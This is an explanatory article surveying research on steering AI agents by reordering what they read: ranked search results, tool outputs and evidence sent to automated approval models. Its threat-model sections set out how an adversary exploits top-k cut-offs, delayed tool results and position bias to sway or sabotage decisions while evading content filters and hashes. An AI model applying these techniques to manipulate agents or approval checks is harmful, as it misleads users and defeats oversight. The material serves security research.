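# Steering AI agents by changing the order of what they read

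## What can an adversary do who controls only the order?

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, reads what they return and acts on it. It might search the web or go through a mailbox, then answer a question, buy something or run a command. Much of what it acts on comes in lists ordered by other people's software, such as search results, product listings, retrieved documents or the outputs of several tools. Language models often respond to the order of a list as well as its contents, so an adversary could influence an agent by controlling the order, even without being able to change a word of what it reads.

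### How a list reaches the model

Suppose a user asks an agent to recommend a water filter. The model writes a search query. A ranker, the component that orders documents, products or tools before the model reads them, scores the items in its collection against that query and sorts them by score. Many rankers convert the query and each document into lists of numbers and measure how well the lists match. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) writes the score of a document d for a query x as s(x, d) = sim(f(x), g(d)), where f converts the query, g converts the document and sim measures the match. The top-k cut-off then lets only the first k ranked items through to the model. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested search agents in which a search call returned at most ten results.

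The agent's software pastes the surviving items into the context, which is all the text the model is given to produce its next output. The model then either answers or searches again. If it searches again, what it read in the first round affects the next query, so an early list can influence later ones. The simplest version of this process is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches documents and places them in the context, and the model uses them to answer a question. RAG often involves only one search.

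Tool calls can also affect the order in which an agent reads evidence. To save time, an agent can call several tools in parallel, for example to get prices, test results and delivery dates. Some systems return the outputs in the order of the requests. Others pass along each output as soon as its tool finishes, and *ChronosAttack* (Moafi and Vashagh, 2026) points out that the speed of the tools then determines the order in which the model reads the evidence. The natural order is the order in which the items would arrive without an attacker.

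A person can spread five printouts across a desk and read them in any order, but a language model receives them as one long text. Something has to determine which document comes first, even if nobody meant to rank them.

### The order-only adversary and its stronger relatives

An order-only adversary can rearrange the items a model reads but cannot add, remove or edit any. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, give only this power to a person who submits evidence to an automated approval check and wants approval. Moafi and Vashagh study a slightly weaker adversary, who can delay tool results but not speed them up, and must keep each delay short enough that the system does not treat the call as failed.

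Three stronger adversaries turn up throughout work on agent security.

| Adversary | Power over what the model reads | What a check on content could find |
|---|---|---|
| Order-only | Rearranges a fixed set of items | Nothing, since every item is authentic and present |
| Selecting | Decides which authentic items appear | No bad item, only a lopsided set |
| Editing | Writes or alters items, such as a fake review | The false or altered text |
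| Instruction-planting | Hides a command to the agent inside an item | The command |

*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) considers a selecting adversary, where a ranker, recommender or memory system builds a one-sided context from individually ordinary documents. Chen and colleagues study an editing adversary, who publishes pages for the agent to find. In indirect prompt injection, an adversary plants a hidden instruction in content the agent reads to make it act for the attacker.

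These adversaries do not run strictly from weakest to strongest. The attacker in Chen and colleagues' setting can write whole web pages but cannot change the search engine's ranking algorithm, so in one respect it has less power than the order-only adversary. A seller who rewrites a product page to climb the results belongs in the editing row, whatever the effect on the ranking.

The order-only case is worth isolating because it rules out other explanations for a change in an agent's choice. If only the order has changed, the cause can't be a false claim, a missing document or a hidden command.

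### How control of order becomes control of selection

When a model reads only the top k items in a ranking, an adversary who controls the order can also change which items it reads. Suppose ten items are ranked from A to J and k = 5, so the model reads A, B, C, D and E. If the adversary moves C from third place to sixth, D, E and F each move up one place, and the model reads A, B, D, E and F. The agent now sees F instead of C, even though C is still on the ranker's list, unaltered.

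An adversary who controls the order has more power if they can act before the cut-off. After the cut-off, they can only shuffle the five items that got through, which gives 5! = 120 different contexts, all containing the same evidence. An adversary who reorders all ten items before the cut-off chooses both which five the model reads (252 ways) and their order (120 ways), for a total of 30,240 possible contexts. If five of the ten happen to favour one product, the agent can end up reading only those five, all of them genuine. With millions of documents and a cut-off of five or ten, controlling the ranking is close to choosing freely from all the available evidence. Xu and colleagues showed that a malicious ranker of this sort, without altering the collection, could lower the quality of an agent's answers by 19 to 31 points out of 100 on the questions that triggered it.

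Splitting results into pages has a similar but weaker effect, since readers can still ask for page two, though few people do. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), the announcement of its Google Shopping decision, reports that the ten results on page one received about 95% of all clicks on ordinary results, while the first result on page two received about 1%. On average, Google's search engine had placed even the best-ranked rival comparison-shopping service on page four. Although this demotion removed nothing from the results, some rivals saw sudden drops in traffic of 80% or more. An agent can easily fetch page two, but only if its software allows the request and the model makes it.

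The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) already groups the power to order results with the power to select them. It defines ranking as the relative prominence that a service gives to what it offers, even when the user sees only one result. Choosing that one result would ordinarily count as selection, but the Act treats it as ranking with a cut-off of one.

When an agent acts before all its documents arrive, their order also determines which ones it can use. *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of an agent that had to compare the death dates of two film directors. Both runs received the same six documents in different orders, and the agent had to use its only search after the second document arrived. In one run, the page naming a director had already arrived, so the agent looked up his biography and found the date. In the other,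 that page had not arrived, so the agent used its search to find out who he was. Both runs had all six documents by the end, but only one reached the right answer. Sorting the documents that have arrived does not help here, because the agent still lacks the page it needs when it searches.

It makes sense to count an adversary as order-only if, when the model decides, its context contains the same items it would have without the adversary. If rearranging the items changed which ones were there, the adversary controlled selection, even though it never deleted anything.

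Reordering items before a cut-off is applied can change which items the model reads, so an order effect reported by such a test may really be an effect of missing evidence. Usman found a model whose decisions shifted when the selection of items changed but not detectably when the same 50 items came in a different order. Chen and colleagues likewise saw no significant effect of rank position in the one model on which they tested it.

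### Who controls the order in practice

Search engines are the obvious case, and regulators have treated their control of order as a real power for years. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for promoting its own comparison-shopping service and demoting competitors. In 2026, it fined Google €890 million, including €460 million for favouring the company's own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services in search results, and talks continue over how the decision applies to Google's AI-written answers (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

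Sellers on marketplaces can profit from the order of listings without owning the ranker. They can often buy a "boost", which raises a product's score in return for a payment or a higher commission. Denmark's competition authority describes this practice in a note for the OECD's *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026). It argues that platforms deliberately design the order of their listings, and that no ranking of products on several attributes at once can be neutral, because somebody has to choose the weights. In the authority's own research on online travel agencies, a boost raised demand for a hotel room four times as much as a price discount did. That research concerned human customers, and agents may not behave the same way.

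The other systems that control order are less visible. Directories and agent frameworks list the tools an agent may use, and the order of that list may come from a sorting rule that a programmer picked once and forgot. Feed and inbox sorters determine which messages an agent reads first. Memory systems determine which past events return to the context. The software that schedules tool calls sets the order of their results. Moafi and Vashagh note that an attacker might not need to control that software, since overloading the machine's disk or processor, or slowing down a data source, can make one tool finish after another.

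Some companies use a second model to allow or block each of an agent's actions after reading the evidence for it. The party who wants the approval may also arrange that evidence. Bounite and Iklassov tested models in this role, and most changed many of their decisions when only the order of the evidence changed. The researchers add that often nobody has chosen the order, because it comes from a random seed or a library's default setting.

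Most defences for agents inspect content, so they can't detect an attack that changes only the order. A filter for malicious instructions finds none, and a fact-checker finds only the claims that were there before. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a character of the text, still matches for every item. A single hash over the whole list in sequence would expose someone who shuffled the list between the ranker and the agent. It would not expose a dishonest ranker, because the hash would be computed from the dishonest order. To tell that an order is wrong, a checker needs an independent standard for the right one, and most lists don't have one.

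### Order sensitivity and steering

Moafi and Vashagh distinguish order sensitivity from steering, a distinction that matters for nearly every experiment in the area. A decision is order-sensitive if reordering the same items changes it, in whatever direction. Steering is moving a decision toward an option the attacker chose in advance. An agent may respond to order without an attacker being able to get the outcome it wants.

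Suppose a company's agent has to pick one of three couriers after reading three reports, on price (P), reliability (R) and emissions (E). Alder is the cheapest courier, Birch the most reliable and Cedar the cleanest. The attacker works for Cedar and can put the reports in any order. The natural order is P, R, E.

| Order of the reports | Agent's choice |
|---|---|
| P, R, E (natural) | Alder |
| P, E, R | Alder |
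| E, P, R | Alder |
| R, P, E | Birch |
| R, E, P | Birch |
| E, R, P | Birch |

This agent is sensitive to order because it picks Alder whenever the price report comes before the reliability report, and Birch otherwise. Among the 15 pairs of the six possible orders, the choices differ in 9, or 60%. Another measure of this dependence, used by Moafi and Vashagh, is mutual information, which is how much knowing the order reduces uncertainty about the choice. Here it is one bit, because the six orders split evenly between two choices and the order determines the choice.

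However, Cedar's target rate (the share of trials in which the agent picks the attacker's chosen option) is 0% under all six orders, so searching for a better order would not help.

If the attacker works for Birch instead, moving the reliability report to the front raises the target rate from 0% to 100%, so the same agent with the same table is completely steerable. An attacker working for Alder has nothing to gain, because the agent already chooses Alder in the natural order. For this reason, Moafi and Vashagh measure an attack by how much it raises the target rate above the rate in the natural order. Cedar's attacker cannot win the contract but can take it away from Alder. It is much easier for an adversary to make a rival lose than to make a particular option win.

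The example leaves out that real models often give different answers to identical input, so some of the disagreement between two orders is noise. An order effect has to exceed the same-order baseline, which is how often decisions differ when the identical input is run again. If repeats of one order disagree 10% of the time and runs under different orders disagree 13% of the time, order accounts for very little of the disagreement.

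Mixed results like Cedar's also occur with real models. In one of Moafi and Vashagh's tasks, all four models were sensitive to order, but the attack order the researchers had fixed beforehand raised the target rate for only two.

### When order is honest information

An agent that responds to order may be doing its job, because order often means something. A good search engine puts a page first because it is probably the most relevant, so an agent that ignored the page's position would be discarding evidence. The Danish note to the OECD acknowledges that ranking algorithms make decisions simpler and help customers find relevant products at lower cost. In a conversation, an email thread or a log of events, order is part of the meaning. "She resigned, then they promoted him" tells a different story if the two events are swapped. Bounite and Iklassov therefore restrict their method to collections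 that aren't meant to be ordered, and exclude conversations and free text.

Usman makes the related point about selection that an agent is supposed to update on relevant evidence. On this view, the security problem begins when an agent or its developer treats an untrusted ranker's output as representative of the evidence.

The objection is partly right, depending on what produced the order. Which server replied first has no bearing on which courier is best. In Moafi and Vashagh's experiments, the agents were explicitly instructed not to treat arrival order as a sign of importance, reliability or relevance. Their choices still changed with the order, which is hard to call anything but an error. Search rank is harder to judge because it can reflect relevance, but relevance does not explain the whole response, at least in people. The European Commission reported that the same result lost about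 half its clicks when it moved from first place to third.

A bought position is even harder to detect, because it looks the same as an earned one. In the Danish authority's survey, 45% of firms that sell through online marketplaces were unsure how the ranking worked, even though they have a financial stake in it. An agent that sees only the finished list is in no better position to know. If it has good reason to rely on rank when the ranker is honest, it will rely just as much on a paid rank.

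## Why does a language model's output depend on order?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token with a weighted average of information from other tokens, giving more weight to those that look relevant. Attention by itself ignores order, so shuffling the tokens only shuffles the results. A model with nothing more could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so designers add a rule about which tokens can attend to which and a signal of each token's position. Both still operate when the text is a list in no particular order.

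Training may add a third cause by teaching the model to treat the first item as the best. For agents that take notes as they read, the note-taking is a fourth cause.

### Causal masking gives early items more routes to the answer

A language model writes by predicting one token after another, so designers use causal masking, which stops each token from attending to later ones. When an agent reads a price report and then a reliability report, the model can use the price report to interpret the reliability report, but not the reverse. Swapping the reports changes how the model represents both.

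Giving the model the whole prompt twice gets around this, because tokens in the second copy can draw on the full text. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested this on Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched off. Repetition improved results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened them in none. With reasoning on, it made little difference, perhaps because reasoning models often learn to repeat parts of the request themselves.

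Causal masking also lets early items influence the answer through the items that follow them. Suppose a two-layer model reads a list of three single-token items, A, B and C, and predicts the next word from C's position. If each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it, A attends only to itself, B's attention is split equally between A and B, and C's is split equally among all three.

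| Item | Paths to the final position | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|
| A | A→A→C, A→B→C, A→C→C | 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/9 = 11/18 (61%) |
| B | B→B→C, B→C→C | 1/6 + 1/9 = 5/18 (28%) |
| C | C→C→C | 1/9 = 2/18 (11%) |

With one layer, the three shares would be equal. With ten, A's share would be 99.8%.

Before training, when a model's weights are random, its attention is roughly even. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives the general formula for this case. After H layers, a token a fraction x of the way through a long text has influence proportional to (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!. With two layers, a token a tenth of the way in has more than three times the influence of one at the halfway point (2.30 against 0.69).

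Wu, Wang and colleagues proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) that the drift towards the start does not require attention to be spread evenly. In their theorem, the first token's share of the cumulative attention tends to 1 as layers are added, whatever the text. The share of any later token j shrinks at least as fast as C(1 − (j−1)ε)^t after t layers, where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the model's weights stay bounded, and it leaves out the residual connection, a component of real transformers that matters a great deal.

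The same researchers trained small networks to find the relevant one of eight labelled items, placing it equally often in every position so that the data did not favour the start. Deeper networks still did better when the relevant item came early, whichever positional signal they used. This is good evidence that causal masking can cause an early bias on its own, and it makes masking the best established of the four causes.

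### Positional encodings favour recent items

A positional encoding represents where tokens are or how far apart they are. A simple version, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between tokens. If the penalty is m per token, a token's weight is multiplied by about e^(−m) for each additional token of distance. Many current models instead use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate the model's internal representations by an angle that depends on position. Wu and colleagues show that RoPE can also weaken attention over distance, though much more gradually. Their proof covers only the slowest-rotating part of the encoding, which trained models seem to rely on most.

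Within a single layer, recent tokens have the advantage, but over many layers causal masking favors earlier ones. For the ALiBi-style penalty, Wu and colleagues calculate that the influence of a token x steps back after t layers varies with C(t+x, x) · e^(−mx), where C(t+x, x) counts the paths. It peaks at x = t/(e^m − 1). With m = 0.1 and 32 layers, the most influential token would be about 304 steps back, and doubling the layers would double that distance.

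That curve has one peak and falls on both sides, the opposite of a U. A stronger penalty moves the peak towards the end of the text, and more layers move it towards the start. The decay is well established for ALiBi, which includes it by design, but it is less general for RoPE.

### How the two can produce a U-shaped curve

These two forces produce a U only if the model has residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Part of a token's information therefore bypasses attention and stays at that token's position. The final token benefits most because its information can pass directly through every layer.

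To include this in the three-item example, we can let half of each token's information bypass attention in each layer. To add distance decay, we can reduce the attention weight with each step back, then rescale the weights to add up to one.

| Two-layer model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal masking only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| With weight halved per step back | 32% | 35% | 33% |
| With bypass, no decay | 32% | 24% | 44% |
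| With bypass, weight cut 10% per step | 29% | 24% | 47% |
| With bypass, weight halved per step | 15% | 23% | 62% |

The third and fourth rows show a U-shaped pattern. Strong decay removes it, leaving only a preference for recent items. In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) use more general mathematics to reach a compatible result, that neither causal masking nor the residual path alone forces a U shape.

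The example overstates the last item's advantage, because the model also predicts from C's position. In a real prompt, the final token usually belongs to the question or an instruction, so the bypass mostly helps that text. Any advantage for the last document in a list must come mostly from something else, such as being close to the end.

Experiments had found the U before anyone had a theory of it. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. For each they assembled 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were the most relevant passages a search system could find that didn't contain it. The researchers then moved the answer passage through the list, changing nothing else, and checked whether the model's output included a correct answer. These are some of the results with 20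 passages:

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 56.1% with no passages, which was better than it did when the answer was in the tenth passage. Claude-1.3's score varied by only about four points as the answer's position changed. All these models are long obsolete, and their task was to find the one right passage, not to choose between options that each had merits. Because the passages were the same each time, the experiment isolates the effect of order, but it doesn't show that anyone could steer a decision.

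### How well does the theory fit real models?

Chowdhury found that the U was already present in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights, by measuring how much a small change to each token would alter the final state. Removing RoPE made almost no difference. Tokens at either end of the text had about 100 times the influence of those at the bottom of the U. In the trained version of the model, the ratio was about 1,000, and the high-influence region at the end had spread over the last 10–15% of the text. This spread is probably why the final document benefits from recency, as well as the question after it.

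In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026), Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues tested ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. For each layer, they measured how much of the information came through attention and how much through the bypass, then used those proportions to predict each position's influence. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average gap between prediction and measurement was 0.09, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. When they left out the bypass, as the 2025 theorem does, the gap was 0.62. They also turned the strength of attention up or down in six models, and the theory correctly predicted the direction of the resulting change in all 24 comparisons.

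Their mathematics also explains why real models don't collapse onto the first token. In an infinitely deep model, the outcome depends on the sum over all layers of λ, the weight each layer gives to attention. Later tokens keep some influence if this sum is finite, but the first token eventually has all the influence if it is infinite. Real models have only a few dozen layers, so they never reach either limit.

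These findings concern influence, which is different from accuracy or making a particular choice. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between their curves and accuracy to future work, and Chowdhury doesn't claim to measure accuracy either. Attention weights are even less closely tied to a decision. They show how information moves inside a model, not how much a token affects the prediction, as Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) point out in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*. For example, in *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly over 80 options and Phi-4-mini gave more to the later ones, yet both chose early options disproportionately often.

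Architecture therefore creates an initial bias towards certain positions, which training can change substantially. Liu and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was biased only towards passages near the end of its input, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions were biased towards both the beginning and the end. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B through further training on long texts. At first the model assigned low probability to correct answers when the relevant sentence was 30–80% of the way through the input. More training substantially reduced this dip.

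### Learned habits from ranked lists

The text that models learn from contains many search results, league tables and "best of" articles, where the first item is meant to be the best. Models probably learn something from this pattern, but it is unclear how much of the order effect it explains.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea by shuffling the passages that did not contain the answer and telling the models that the search results were in random order. Accuracy still followed a U-shaped curve. It fell slightly when the answer came first and rose slightly when the answer was in the middle or at the end, as one would expect if a ranking habit were a minor cause of the curve.

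Instruction tuning, the later stage of training in which models learn to follow requests, did not create the U-shaped curve in MPT-30B, which had one before this stage as well as after it. Tuning had been considered a possible cause because those requests often come at the start of the text. If anything, it narrowed the gap between the best and worst positions, from nearly 10 points to around 4.

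*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) ran a similar check on why models do much worse on multiple-choice questions when the question and options come before the passage instead of after it. If the cause were unfamiliarity with this format, instruction-tuned models should have a larger gap, because their training favours the usual format. But the gaps were nearly identical across nine pairs of tuned and untuned models, and showing the models up to five examples of the unusual format raised accuracy by only 3.1%. Causal masking is the more likely cause, since it prevents the model from using the passage when it processes options that come earlier.

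Still, training data can make a model favor certain positions. When Wu and colleagues trained their small networks on data in which the relevant item was always first or last, networks with positional encodings developed a U-shaped pattern, but they did not when the item's position was random. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, trained GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch to recall lists of 64 items. Models trained to recall the whole list in any order tended to start from the beginning. Models trained to recall only the last few items showed a recency effect, and GPT-2 models trained on both tasks showed a U-shaped pattern. The Llama model trained on both tasks recalled nearly everything, but began from either end of the list.

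Salvatore and colleagues also found that architecture and training jointly influence the effect of order. On the whole-list task, a recurrent network, which reads from left to right, favoured early items. T5, whose encoder lets every token attend in both directions, was about equally likely to start anywhere in the list.

These experiments show that training can instil positional preferences, at least in small models on artificial tasks. It is still a conjecture that large models learned to equate "first" with "best" from ranked lists on the web. A direct test would train two models on the same text, with the ranked lists shuffled for one of them, which none of these experiments did.

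### Notes and provisional choices

Agents often write while they read, for example by summarising each document before opening the next or noting which option they currently prefer. This text is added to the context, so it can affect everything the agent writes afterwards.

Suppose an agent comparing two couriers would rate Alder 7 out of 10 and Birch 8, and replaces its favourite only when a new option is at least 2 points better. It picks whichever courier it reads about first, because the ratings are only 1 point apart. Its choice therefore depends on order even though its ratings don't. An attacker could exploit such a rule without knowing anything about attention.

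Notes affect later output because of how language models work. How often agents behave like this one has to be measured, and the closest evidence here involves no notes. Lin and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of 80 options and identified the wrong answer it rated highest before they added the right one. The later they inserted the right answer, the less often it displaced that wrong answer. This happened within a single reading, so it shows that early preferences can be hard to overturn, but it doesn't show whether writing them down makes them harder to overturn. Moafi and Vashagh examine provisional decisions in agents more directly.

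### Some questions need the order

Wu, Kuai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Knowledge Is Not Static* that a system which treats retrieved evidence as an unordered set cannot answer some questions properly. Formally, they claim that for some pieces of evidence a and b and some question q, P(y | a, b, q) ≠ P(y | b, a, q), which means the probabilities of the possible answers y depend on which piece comes first.

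Their proof uses the example of a storm approaching a port. Ninety-six hours before the expected landfall, the storm is a tropical depression. With 48 hours left, it has grown to Category 2 and the port lies within its possible path. With 12 hours left, the chance of gale-force winds exceeds 80%, and the port restricts ships. The question is whether the restriction was justified. In chronological order, the evidence shows a growing danger and supports "yes". If the order is reversed, the restriction comes before its justification, which the researchers say supports "premature".

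The example shows how a model's answer might change with the order of the statements, but not that the correct answer should. Each statement includes its own time, so a careful reader could put all three back in sequence, and the restriction would be equally justified in whatever order they arrived. The correct answer could depend on the order if the statements had no times. "The port restricted ships" and "the storm reached Category 2" support different verdicts depending on which happened first, and if neither has a date, the order of the list may be the only record of that.

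Wu, Kuai and colleagues used GPT-4o to answer questions about storms and ports. It scored 0.534 when it read the retrieved evidence as an ordered chain and 0.487 when it read the same evidence shuffled. The evidence included time labels such as "T-48", so the model could in principle have restored the order. The score may therefore have dropped more because the shuffled version was harder to read than because information was lost.

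If every item states its time, an agent can sort the items itself and ignore the order in which they arrived. But ignoring that order can discard some of the evidence if the times are missing.

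## How much does reordering retrieved documents change answers and citations?

Researchers can measure an order effect by giving a model the same question and documents in several orders and counting how often its answer changes. Some of those changes would happen even if the order stayed the same, so the count means little unless it is compared with how often the answer changes across repeated runs in one order.

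### Flip rates and the same-order baseline

In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) put each question to a model six times, varying the order of the documents. A question counts as a flip if even one of the six answers differs from the others, and the flip rate is the share of questions that flip.

A measure this strict picks up a lot of noise. A model that ignores order but gives a stray answer at random 5% of the time has about a 74% chance (0.95⁶) of producing its usual answer in all six runs, so its flip rate would be about 26%. With three runs per question the rate would be about 14%, and with two it would be about 10%. Flip rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same number of runs.

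For their same-order baseline, Paruchuri and colleagues ran a single order six times and counted flips in the same way. They then subtracted the baseline from the flip rate:

Δ = (flip rate across six orders) − (flip rate across six runs of one order)

For the imaginary model, Δ is 26% − 26% = 0, as it should be. Only this excess matters for security, because the baseline flips happen whether or not anyone is attacking, and an adversary can't control them.

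Researchers tested models on 150 difficult medical questions with retrieved passages, using temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as its provider allows. Gemini-Pro 3.1 flipped on 20% of questions across six orders and on 11% across six identical runs. That is about 30 flips, of which 16 or 17 would probably have happened without any reordering, so the order effect is the remaining 9 points. Gemini-Flash 3 flipped on 21% and 15%, which leaves 6 points. The margin of error on each flip rate is about 8 points, so Flash's excess could easily be chance, and Pro's only slightly exceeds that margin.

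The subtraction can miss effects of order, because a question whose answer already flips on repetition can't show a further effect from reordering. The problem gets worse at higher temperatures, which make a model's output more random. In a wider test at temperature 0, Gemini's excess was about 5 points for passages and just over 2 for ranked documents. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1, it fell to about 1 point for both. But at those higher temperatures, accuracy still varied between orders by 10 points for passages and 5 for ranked documents, even after the researchers removed random variation. So a small excess is weak evidence that order has no effect when a model's output is noisy.

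### Flip rates in models from 2026

The same researchers tested 18 models in May 2026, six from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and the rest with downloadable weights. In one test, the models read a flat list of three to six passages, and in another, they read two to six whole documents presented as ranked search results. The researchers told them to read every item before answering.

| Model | Flip rate, passages | Flip rate, ranked documents |
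|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 13% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 11% |
| Gemini-Flash 3 | 20% | 13% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 23% | 26% |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 40% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28% | 33% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 46% | 19% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 42% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 72% | 41% |
| Average of all 18 | 41% | 26% |

More capable models generally flipped less often, but larger models did not always do so. On ranked documents, the 38-billion-parameter InternVL model flipped almost twice as often as the 8-billion-parameter one.

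The rates in the table are raw, with no baseline subtracted. The researchers ran the same-order control at temperature 0 only on the two Gemini models. They ran it on the downloadable models at temperatures of 0.7 and 1, so those baselines don't match the table's rates. For ranked documents, Gemini's raw rates were 8% and 13%, but its excess over the control was only about 2 points, which suggests that most of those flips were noise. The test also raised the raw rates by comparing short answers as text, so a rewording could count as a flip, and by including some questions that the documents didn't answer, which left the model guessing.

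The evidence for the other commercial models is only indirect. In a separate check, three identical runs disagreed 29% of the time for ChatGPT 5.5 but only 6% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7, so noise is much more likely to explain ChatGPT's flips than Claude's. But when the researchers ran each order three times and counted flips between the majority answers, the flip rates of all six commercial models stayed within 4 points of their earlier values. The same vote would cut the imaginary model's flip rate from 26% to about 4%, so occasional stray answers can't explain most of the flips. However, questions on which a model is almost evenly split would keep flipping despite the vote, even if the order didn't change.

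A model's stated confidence gives little warning that reordering will change its answer. On the medical questions, seven models also rated their confidence, and their flip rates exceeded their stated doubt by 9 points (Claude Opus 4.7) to 62 points (ChatGPT 5.4-mini). Part of this gap arises because a flip rate counts any disagreement in six runs, while the stated doubt concerns one answer. The imaginary model could state its 5% doubt accurately and still have a gap of 21 points, but a gap of 62 points is harder to explain this way.

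These flip rates don't measure steering, because they also count wrong answers that reordering corrects. The change in accuracy is a better guide to the possible damage. Across 26 combinations of Gemini model and question set, some involving images or multiple-choice options, accuracy averaged 62.9% with a single run. Picking the worst of the six orders would have lowered it to 58.0%, and picking the best would have raised it to 67.4%, though some of that range is noise too.

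### Why average accuracy barely moves

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that order hardly matters in realistic retrieval. They first ran an artificial test like the one in "Lost in the Middle", moving one passage that contained the answer through a list of five. With that passage in the first through fifth positions, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, was 80.8%, 79.0%, 79.2%, 79.9% and 82.7%. Across their tests of this kind, position changed accuracy by up to about 5 points.

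The other four passages in that list were nearly harmless, which real search results often aren't. To score how misleading a passage p is for a question q, the researchers gave a model that passage alone and told it to abstain if the passage didn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(abstain | q, p)

They called a passage a hard distractor if it scored above 0.8 and a weak one if it scored below 0.2. Hard distractors benefited from position just as relevant passages do. In the Qwen model, their distracting effect was 36–44% at the beginning or end of the list and 28–34% in the middle.

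Then the researchers switched to whatever a search system actually returned, using 500 questions from each of three standard collections. They compared five ways of arranging the top five passages. Here are the results for the best-performing search system, as percentages of correct answers:

| Arrangement | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-ranked passage first | 68.5 | 69.1 | 74.3 |
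| Best-ranked passage last | 71.3 | 69.6 | 74.4 |
| Random order | 71.0 | 69.9 | 74.6 |
| Best-ranked passages in the model's favoured positions | 71.7 | 69.6 | 74.3 |
| Likely distractors in its least favoured positions | 70.8 | 69.3 | 75.5 |

No arrangement differed significantly from random order. Cuconasu and colleagues attribute this to good search systems ranking both relevant passages and hard distractors near the top. With the stronger search systems, over 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten. Moving top-ranked passages into favoured positions therefore helps the right passage on some questions and the misleading one on others, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

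This is good evidence for a developer deciding whether to rearrange search results. It is much less reassuring about an adversary, because changes to individual answers can cancel out in the average. Suppose a new order changes 150 of 1,500 answers from right to wrong and another 150 from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same, even though a fifth of the answers have changed in correctness.

An adversary can also choose a different order for each question. If it can tell the relevant passage from the distractor, it can put whichever one it prefers in the favoured position. In the controlled experiment, with one relevant passage, one hard distractor and three weak ones, the Qwen model's accuracy ranged from 71.5% to 76.7% depending on where the relevant passage and the hard distractor were placed. The difference is only about 5 points, but it comes from applying the same few placements to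 every question. An attacker who searches for the worst order on each question could lower accuracy further.

Distractors don't fully explain the effects of order. *Stable-RAG*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found that answers varied with the order of five documents even when the one containing the answer stayed first. *Rank4Gen* (2026) tried every order of documents that were all relevant to the question, so there were no distractors to cancel the benefit of a good position. It found substantial differences in performance, though these came from varying both the selection and the order.

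The flip rates are therefore compatible with the flat accuracy figures, since reordering can change a fair number of individual answers while barely changing average accuracy. The two sets of experiments also used different models, and Cuconasu and colleagues tested only short factual questions, for which a second source rarely justifies a different answer.

### With two matched sources, the first one wins

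Search agents usually link to the pages that support their answers. Citations are a closer measure of steering than flip rates, because an adversary can choose in advance which page it wants the agent to cite.

Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, had GPT-4o collect 100 product reviews, replaced the brand names with invented ones, and generated pairs of sources that differed in only one respect, such as whether they mentioned a price. They gave a model a question and a search result containing only the two sources, then recorded which source it linked to first. To test the effect of position, they used pairs with matching content and varied only which source came first. They ran 1,200 of these position trials on each of six models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2.

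The first source won almost every time. Vishwakarma and colleagues report this as an odds ratio, which compares the chances of winning with the chances of losing. A value of 1 would mean that position made no difference. The lowest value among the six models was 1,795, and four were above 10,000. Taken literally, odds of 1,795 to 1 mean one loss in about 1,800 trials, which is more than the researchers ran on any model. They warn that their statistical method produces enormous values when one side nearly always wins. It makes sense to read all six as "almost always" and ignore the differences between them.

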